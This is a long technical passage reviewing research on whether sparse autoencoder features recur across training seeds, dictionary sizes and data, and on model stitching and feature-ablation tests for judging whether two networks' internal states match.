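Training reduces the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ while keeping the number of active features small. Without this limit, many dictionaries could rebuild every pattern perfectly. Some SAEs limit the number of active features with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A typical SAE for GPT-2 represents each 768-coordinate pattern with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on any token.

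Two SAEs may list the same features in different orders, as Paulo and Belrose note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), but the dictionaries need no other alignment because both consist of vectors in the same layer's activation space. Most implementations also give every decoder direction a length of 1. The cosine between two decoder directions therefore measures how similar the two features' contributions to the reconstruction are. A high cosine doesn't guarantee that removing either feature would have the same effect on the model's output.

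### Features without a counterpart

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

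The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. The cosines fell into two groups. Some features had close matches, while others, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were nearly unrelated to their assigned partners. Training more SAEs on the Pythia layer reduced the number of orphans only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

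Many orphans are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted which other texts would activate the feature. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner responded to word fragments, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE could easily have concluded that the model has no feature for such citations.

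Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the same features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. That share rose to 29% with 50 million tokens.

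Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, if four conditions hold and there is enough data, a run on a random sample of the data will recover the same features as a run on all of it.

1. Both runs have the same objective.
2. The average loss on the training data approaches the true average loss.
3. Training gets close to the best possible solution.
4. All the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

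Paulo and Belrose blame the third condition, since an SAE's loss has many local optima where training can get stuck. If the fourth condition fails, better training won't help, because several different dictionaries are equally good.

### Blue squares and Einstein

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features are the basic units of a model's representations. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They varied dictionary size instead of the seed.

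To test completeness, they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, using SAEs trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2. Features that had no match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

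Larger dictionaries also divide features that smaller ones already contain, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. Some features in larger dictionaries closely resemble several features in a smaller one, which suggests that they are combinations of those features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to represent a blue square, one for the colour and one for the shape. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own direction, so it needs only one. The pressure to use few features at a time therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the network represents only six properties.

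To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four directions from a new set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The sums captured only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Still, given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time.

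These results limit what agreement between seeds can show. A feature that reappears with every seed can still be a combination of simpler ones, because the pressure to learn a combination such as "blue square" is the same in every run.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Paulo and Belrose mostly measured what share of a dictionary recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated each feature's probability of recurring. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. Every run used the same data in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one anchor run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

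The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 other runs) and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). About 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were neither. Stable and unstable features differ in what they respond to.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
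|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens that activate a feature | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that contain the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions that contain the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Example | "No longer" and similar negations | Words that start with "Tor" |

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and topics. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, given only feature descriptions and some labelled examples, correctly classified 88 of 100 test features as stable or unstable.

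Stable features also contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable features hardly changed the explained variance, the share of the variation in activation patterns that the SAE reproduces, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. The effects on the model's next-token predictions were similar when the reconstruction replaced the layer's own activation pattern.

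Comparing two networks using only stable features would therefore cover most of what an SAE captures. But it would leave out rarer features that may be just as meaningful, such as Paulo and Belrose's feature for legal citations.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

An unstable feature may be noise, or it may be one of many equally good ways to describe something real. To illustrate the second case, suppose dictionary A has three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has three in the same plane, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, so no pair has a cosine above 0.5, and the dictionaries share no features at a matching threshold of 0.7.

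Yet both can represent every point in the plane exactly, with at most two active features. The table shows this for three points at distance 1 from the centre.

| Point | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 × (0°) | 1 × (60°) + 1 × (300°) |
| 30° | 1.15 × (0°) + 0.58 × (120°) | 1.15 × (60°) + 0.58 × (300°) |
| 60° | 1 × (0°) + 1 × (120°) | 1 × (60°) |

If A's feature at 0 degrees responds to coffee, then B represents coffee as an equal mixture of two features, neither of which a researcher would name "coffee". The two dictionaries span the same plane but divide it into different features. Li and colleagues found much the same in groups of units that spanned a common subspace but had different individual directions.

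The better dictionary depends on the data. If the activation patterns are spread evenly around the circle, turning A by 60 degrees gives B without changing the error or the average number of active features, so the seed determines which one an SAE learns. If every pattern lies at 0, 120 or 240 degrees, A uses one active feature per pattern and B uses two, so the pressure for sparsity favours A.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. They chose 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them generic and 20 in a single plane. Each activation pattern was the sum of eight of these directions. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly. The features they learned for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces these features spanned were more similar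 across runs than expected by chance.

The 20 directions in the plane had generated the data, but the SAEs did not find them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by taking patterns that activated exactly one unstable feature, subtracting the contributions of all the other active features, and clustering what remained. Instability therefore doesn't prove that there is no correct set of features.

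In GPT-2, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable features spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of a vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Better evidence for a shared subspace is that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features captured other runs' unstable features about as well as those runs' own main directions did. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run also worked nearly as well in another. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises from an arbitrary choice of axes.

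### When crowding produces matches

Dictionaries in the plane can also match too easily. If A has directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and B has directions at 45, 135, 225 and 315, each direction is 45 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.707. All the features then count as shared, although the dictionaries still divide the plane at different angles.

This might explain why Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves room to rotate the axes. They measured how crowded each feature is by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. This measure alone ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82% of the time, and it was the best single predictor they tried.

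Most matches between features in crowded regions seem to be genuine. Lim and colleagues found that the activity of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of stable features, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. If crowded features matched only because another direction happened to be nearby, the matched features should often be active on different tokens. The researchers suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run represents with many features.

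### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs disagree because they find different parts of one correct dictionary. They assume that a model represents an input $x$ as

$$f(x) = Az(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are $M$ fixed directions, called atoms, and at most $K$ of the activations in $z(x)$ are above zero. The theory needs two further assumptions.

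The atoms must be sufficiently independent, meaning that for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries satisfies $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$. Two different lists of $K$ active atoms then can't produce the same representation, because otherwise their difference would be a nonzero $v$ with $Av = 0$.

Every set of $K$ atoms must also occur together across the inputs, in proportions varied enough that the activations don't all lie in a few lower-dimensional subspaces.

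Under these assumptions, Peng and colleagues proved that the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one. Their result covers any dictionary that reproduces $f$ exactly and meets the same independence condition. If such a dictionary has the same size and the same limit $K$ as the atomic dictionary, the two are identical except possibly for the order of their features. No such dictionary can have a limit below $K$, whatever its size, and one with fewer than $M$ directions must have a limit of at least $2K$.

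Both earlier examples break an assumption of the theorem. Dictionary A's three directions add up to zero, so they fail the independence condition when two can be active at once ($K=2$). The 20 directions in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial plane fail for the same reason. A single direction can reproduce every blue square only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion, but richness requires their strengths to vary separately. The theorem proves that atoms are unique in any model that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether real models meet them.

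### Which atoms a small dictionary finds

Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ features and a nearly optimal loss recovers atom $i$ whenever

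$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common.

The principle holds only if no atom always accompanies another and the SAE has the right sparsity. Its guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as $\sqrt m$, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover about twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than guaranteed.

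Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and again counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary persist in all larger ones. For Google's Gemini embedding model, 72.6% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, and for Nvidia's Nemotron, 69.4% did. As with Dravid and colleagues' shared units, the test doesn't check whether those five matches match one another.

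The second is that SAEs trained on different texts share the atoms that are common in both. Depending on the pair of training sets, between 26% and 59% of features matched. The match rate for principal components, which depend more on the particular data, was usually about 1% and never above 15%.

The third is that a large enough dictionary contains both broad features and their special cases, even if a broad feature disappears at intermediate sizes. One feature in the smallest Gemini dictionary responded to at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the corresponding feature responded to only 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate "ab" feature responded to most of the rest. In the largest dictionary, the broad feature reappeared and responded to at least 93% of the words in each group.

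Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing some SAE features to molecules. A molecule is a learned direction that mixes several atoms, such as "begins with a" and "begins with ab". Mixing atoms is efficient when an SAE has too few features, and with enough features the atoms separate again. However, the dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones. Feature splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active features. They also used the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so the analysis can't show that those features are atomic.

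### Arbitrary axes or missing atoms?

Peng and colleagues also trained some of the Gemini dictionaries again from a second seed.

| Dictionary size | Active features | Matched in a second seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As dictionaries get larger, the share of features that match across seeds falls steeply, but the number of matching features keeps rising. This fits the recovery principle, according to which each dictionary has a core of common atoms that grows with dictionary size and a long tail of features that training hasn't settled. It also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' account, since the tail could consist of arbitrary axes in shared subspaces.

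The top row supports the earlier point about blue squares. At least 167 of the 470 features that matched across seeds had no match in one or more of the larger dictionaries, so more than a third of the features that looked reproducible at that size depended on the dictionary's size.

The two accounts largely agree about the features that recur across seeds, and in both, these features are more common in the data. They explain the unstable features differently. If those features are arbitrary axes, more training or a larger dictionary won't necessarily make them recur, but if they are rare atoms or molecules, a sufficiently large SAE with the right sparsity should eventually separate them.

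When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. This favours arbitrary axes as the explanation for the instability, at least at a fixed dictionary size. The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 8.0% to 5.1% at GPT-2's seventh layer, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at the same layer of Pythia-160M.

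Results on sparsity are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues suspect that many SAEs allow too few active features, yet several studies found that features became less reproducible when more could be active. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the share of unstable features rose from 5.3% with 32 active features to 11.8% with 80. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features, but only 3% with 256, partly because most features in those SAEs were hardly ever active. These results are consistent with the theory if 256 is above the correct $K$, but nobody knows the correct $K$ for a real model.

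The atomic theory is a good working hypothesis for features that recur across seeds, sizes and training texts. Its more ambitious claim, that larger dictionaries will resolve the remaining cases, needs a test that Peng and colleagues haven't run. Their comparison of seeds stops at 32,768 features, a quarter of the size of their largest dictionary, and covers only one embedding model. The subspace account has more direct evidence from layers inside language models, but its clearest demonstration uses artificial data designed to contain a crowded plane.

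### Training for agreement

The type of SAE has a large effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same GPT-2 layer, with 16,384 features each.

| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
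| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A hierarchical TopK SAE must work with several values of $k$ at once, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. In this comparison, the SAE types that reconstruct activations better have fewer stable features. Researchers who choose an SAE for its reconstruction accuracy may therefore get less reproducible features.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by combining runs. They pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. But removing duplicates brings back the problem of non-transitive matching. Their procedure goes through the features in order and keeps each one whose cosine with every feature kept so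 far is below 0.7. With directions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, it keeps two features if it starts at 0 but only one if it starts at 40.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features that remained in use, the share that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features, the penalty cut the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

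Some reported gains in stability come from how researchers set up the comparison. Archetypal SAEs (Fel et al., 2025) restrict each decoder direction to a weighted average of representative data points. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the runs used to demonstrate their stability had all started from the same decoder directions. The dictionaries were identical before training, so their agreement afterwards was no evidence that training leads different runs to the same features. When they started archetypal SAEs from random directions instead, the average cosine distance between runs (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

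Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosines can be misleadingly high if researchers don't first subtract the average activation pattern. Vectors that all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction have high cosines with one another, however much they differ otherwise. For one layer of Pythia-160M, the data points used to initialize archetypal SAEs had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another before the average pattern was subtracted and 0.002 after.

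*Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a method that ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction by requiring the two vectors to have an inner product of 1. This removes some of the freedom that lets runs diverge. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features, the method made the dictionaries from different runs more similar throughout training.

Most of these experiments vary only the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order in every run, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Their figures may therefore overstate how consistently features would reappear in a completely independent run.

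### Dictionaries for a network that has learned nothing

SAEs can also find features with plausible descriptions in language models that have random weights and so have learned nothing, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). This is possible because even a random network passes on information about which tokens it received.

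Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with their measure of stability. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. Many features again received high-scoring descriptions, but few reappeared in other runs. This held over a wide range of cosine thresholds, whereas SAEs for the trained GPT-2 had a large group of stable features. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and training a second SAE is a useful check before looking for the same feature in another network.

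## Testing a match by its effect on the output

Two SAE features with nearly the same decoder direction can still be active on different inputs, so some researchers count two internal states as the same if they affect the rest of the network in the same way. This test takes account of Fodor and Lepore's point that the same pattern of activity can have different effects in different brains. Researchers have applied it by swapping whole layers between networks and by removing single features.

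### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Godfrey and colleagues used model stitching to join image classifiers trained from different seeds. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. It connects the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver) through a small extra layer (the stitch), and the researcher trains only the stitch. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own error.

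The original and shuffled networks from the first section need a stitch because the same hidden pattern leads to the output 3 in one and 0 in the other. A stitch that reorders the three values restores the correct output for every input. A more powerful stitch might learn the whole task by itself, so researchers usually limit the stitch to a single linear map, applied at every position in the image.

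Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds and found a penalty of at most about 3% at every layer they tried. The penalty was at most about 5% when they stitched networks that had learned their features without labels into a network trained with labels. Untrained senders had high penalties, especially in later layers, which suggests that the stitch could not simply learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn much the same internal representations.

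In one of these comparisons, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. One possible reason is that CKA counts differences that need not affect the receiver's output. For example, adding 1,000 random coordinates to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can discard those coordinates.

### Recognising digits without seeing any

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found an early reason to doubt this test. In small image networks, they could stitch a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing patterns that the receiver doesn't normally get but that led to similar results.

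Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested networks that they knew to rely on different information. One network learned to classify handwritten digits by shape, because its training pictures had random background colours. Another learned to classify them by background colour. They then trained a stitch on pictures in which each digit had its own background colour, so that shape and colour agreed. At every depth they tried, the colour network's early layers could replace the shape network's without loss of accuracy.

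The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so another test used a sender trained on plain patches of colour and a receiver trained on grey digits. The stitch was trained and tested on the coloured patches. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every depth, while the receiver's accuracy on its own digits was 99%. A separate experiment joined the front of a photograph classifier to the final layer of a birdsong classifier. The combination sorted photographs into ten categories with 88.4% accuracy, although the birdsong network identified only 78.0% of birdsongs correctly. Joining the networks at earlier layers gave lower accuracy.

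Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's patterns form well-separated clusters. The stitch can map each cluster to a region where the receiver gives the required answer, whatever property of the input produced the cluster. They also stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch with the labels shifted by one, so that a 0 counted as a 1. This stitch also worked, especially in later layers. If a successful stitch were enough for two states to share a concept, the network's state for 0 would represent the same concept as its state for 1.

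Stitching still provides some information, since untrained senders fail and some trained ones did too. But a failure may only mean that training didn't find a good map, and Klabunde and colleagues note that randomness in training the stitch makes the results less stable.

### Stricter ways to train the stitch

Researchers usually train the stitch on the receiver's task, which rewards any pattern that leads to the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity, in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2025), stitched layers within the same network and checked whether each layer was most similar to itself. This held in only 64% of cases for one type of image classifier and 24% for another. The stitch often produced patterns unlike those that normally occur in the receiver. Many scores were nearly perfect, so tiny differences could decide which layer ranked first. But even the last block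 of a network could feed the layers after the first block with almost no loss in performance, although the two blocks do very different work.

Training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own pattern for the same image gave better results, with every layer most similar to itself. However, a close match at one layer can lead to a poor match later. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, stitched DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, two large image models trained on different data with different methods. The converted patterns were very close to the receiver's own at the stitch but much farther from them at the final layer, especially when the stitch was near the input.

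Mai and colleagues therefore first trained the stitch to match the receiver's final patterns, then trained it on the task. This raised the combined model's accuracy on satellite images from 25.1% to 51.7% when the stitch came after the second of DINOv2's 24 layers. Accuracy was low with task training alone largely because that training failed to find a good stitch. The combined models also did better than either model with the same extra layer inserted into it. This suggests that the two models contribute different information, so high accuracy after stitching does not always mean that the models are alike.

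Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to detect differences in the information that networks use. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's layer responds almost exactly as it does to the image. A receiver that relies on properties that don't affect the sender's layer may respond quite differently to the two inputs. The researchers train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own responses to the artificial inputs, then test it on ordinary images.

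In one experiment, the sender relied on coloured pixels added to the images, much as in Dujmović and colleagues' work, while the receiver had learned from ordinary images. Standard stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers, but with the artificial inputs, similarity quickly fell to chance. The method handles this case better. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true functional similarity.

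### Removing a feature and its match

Stitching exchanges whole layers, so it can't show which features two networks share. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li tests features one at a time, using DINOv2 and SigLIP (the predecessor of SigLIP 2). These encoders turn an image into vectors, most of which represent small patches of it.

The test begins with an ablation. Karl Li subtracts one SAE feature's contribution, its activation times its decoder direction, from every vector in a layer, then runs the remaining layers and records the change in the output, $\delta$. Starting again from the intact layer, Karl Li ablates the feature's match in an SAE trained from another seed and records the change $\delta'$. The output error is

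$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

summed over a set of images. The pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first.

Both SAEs belong to the same encoder, so the two effects are changes to the same output and we can subtract one from the other. For two separately trained encoders, we would first need a map between their outputs, or a dictionary trained on both, such as a crosscoder.

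Karl Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them one-to-one with features in the other four by decoder cosine. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting, which Li tested on 500 photographs not used to train the SAEs. A match counts as strong if the cosine between the two features' decoder directions and the cosine between their encoder weights are both above 0.7.

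| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Strong matches | Strong matches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 |

No weak match passed in these settings. At DINOv2's sixth layer, 208 of the 512 strong matches (about 41%) failed, meaning that these pairs had clearly different effects even though a common cosine standard would count them as the same feature. It's unclear why this layer did worst. Its SAEs had many more active features than those at layer 11 (an average of 552, compared with 76), and its ablations passed through more layers before the output. The tolerance matters less, since with a limit of 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.25, the pass rate at layer 6 would be 7.5% or 16.3%, and the three settings would stay in the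 same order.

Several controls show that pairs rarely pass by accident.

- When the second SAE had random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.
- When the second SAE had learned from random patterns with the same covariance as the real ones, one of 5,120 pairs passed across two settings.
- When Karl Li shuffled the matches among the sampled features, none of 4,608 pairs passed.
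- When Karl Li kept an SAE's decoder directions but exchanged the encoder weights among its features, every pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed.

The last control clearly shows that direction alone is not enough. But the controls mostly pair unrelated features. Comparing each feature with its second-best match would show whether the test can also distinguish closely related features.

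A feature might fail because the second SAE splits it into several, so Karl Li also tried replacing each match with up to eight features, chosen to reproduce the first feature's contribution. The number of passes barely changed, rising from 1,790 to 1,795 in the most successful setting and staying at 304 in the least successful. Using a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features raised these numbers to 1,852 and 345. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures.

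### Direction, timing and strength

Running the later layers for every pair takes time, so Karl Li also compared what the two features add at the edited layer. Let $d$ and $d'$ be their decoder directions, and let $z_t$ and $z'_t$ be their activations on the $t$th vector. The layer error has the same form as the output error, with contributions in place of effects:

$$\frac{\sum_t\lVert z'_t d'-z_t d\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert z_t d\rVert^2}.$$

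Because the directions have length 1, expanding the square in the numerator gives

$$\sum_t z_t^2+\sum_t z_t'^2-2(d\cdot d')\sum_t z_tz'_t.$$

Dividing by $\sum_t z_t^2$ then gives

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, and $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, which is 1 if the features are active on the same vectors in the same proportions. The ratio $r$ measures relative strength and is the length of the second list divided by the length of the first.

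The 1 in the formula is the error if the second feature adds nothing. The $r^2$ term adds the size of the second feature's own contribution, and the last term subtracts its overlap with the first feature's contribution. The overlap depends on $c$, $\rho$ and $r$, and the error is zero only if all three are 1.

For given cosines, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. A pair can therefore have a layer error of 0.25 or less only if $c\rho$ is at least about 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they are always active together. Features with nearly the same direction also exceed 0.25 if their activations differ too much. With $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.8$, for instance, the error is at least 0.42.

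A rule that predicts a pass when the layer error is at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule that uses only the decoder and encoder cosines. Karl Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, but it also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and on a new sample of features.

### Halving a feature twice

Neither the layer rule nor the output test defines an equivalence relation. Suppose three features have the same direction and are active on the same vectors in the same proportions, but have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Then $c$ and $\rho$ are both 1, and the layer error simplifies to $(1-r)^2$.

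| First feature | Error for a match of strength 4 | Error for a match of strength 2 | Error for a match of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Strength 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Strength 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Each feature matches itself, so the relation is reflexive. But it isn't symmetric, because a match at half the strength has an error of 0.25 and passes, while the reverse comparison has an error of 1 and fails. It isn't transitive either, because halving the strength twice gives an error of 0.56, which fails. The output test also isn't symmetric or transitive whenever the effects on the output have these relative sizes.

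The error depends on the order of comparison because the difference between the two features is the same in both directions, but we divide it by the size of whichever comes first. Reversing a comparison therefore divides the error by $r^2$, where $r$, for the output test, is the size of the second effect relative to the first. One real pair, at DINOv2's sixth layer, had an output error of 0.217, and its second effect was 0.903 times as large as the first. The pair passes, but in the opposite direction its error would be $0.217/0.903^2$, or 0.266, and it would fail. Karl Li chose this pair because the layer rule mispredicted it, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

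### Would a symmetric score help?

Requiring a pair to pass in both directions makes the relation symmetric, so the features with strengths 4 and 2 no longer match. But the relation isn't transitive. If three features have strengths of 1, 1.4 and 1.96, each neighbouring pair passes, with an error of at most 0.16 in either direction, while the first and third fail because their error is 0.92 in one direction. Ignoring strength doesn't make the relation transitive either. The product $c\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' contributions, so a threshold on it can produce the same chains of near matches as a threshold on decoder cosines.

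Stitching also depends on direction. A layer's input can always stand in for its output, with the layer itself as the stitch, but the output usually can't stand in for the input because the layer discards information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that a comparison needs a good stitch in each direction, and their symmetric score is the lower of the two directions' scores.

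In the exact version of this definition, two representations are similar for a task if neither adds any information about the answer once the other is known. Even this relation is not transitive. Suppose the task is to tell whether exactly one of two independent tosses of a fair coin came up heads. One representation records only the first toss, another records only the second, and a third records nothing. Neither toss alone gives any information about the answer, so the empty representation is similar to each of the other two. But those two aren't similar to each other, because together they determine the answer.

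The asymmetry is useful when we want to know whether one representation can replace another. Bansal and colleagues, for example, found that early layers from a wider network could improve a narrower one, but not the reverse. To decide whether two features are the same concept, we need a symmetric relation, though symmetry alone isn't enough to sort features into classes.

### Other images, outputs and layers

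A pair of features can pass on one set of images and fail on another, because the output error adds up differences over the whole set. Suppose a feature for coffee and its match have identical effects on images of coffee in cups, but the match has no effect on images of coffee in cans. If the images of cans account for 20% of the first feature's total squared effect, the error is 0.2 and the pair passes. On a set containing only images of cans, the error is 1 and the pair fails.

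In Karl Li's experiments, the results were fairly stable across photographs. Between 96.6% and 97.7% of pairs had the same outcome on all four groups of 250 images. But all the images came from COCO, a collection of mostly everyday scenes, so the results may not extend to drawings or medical scans.

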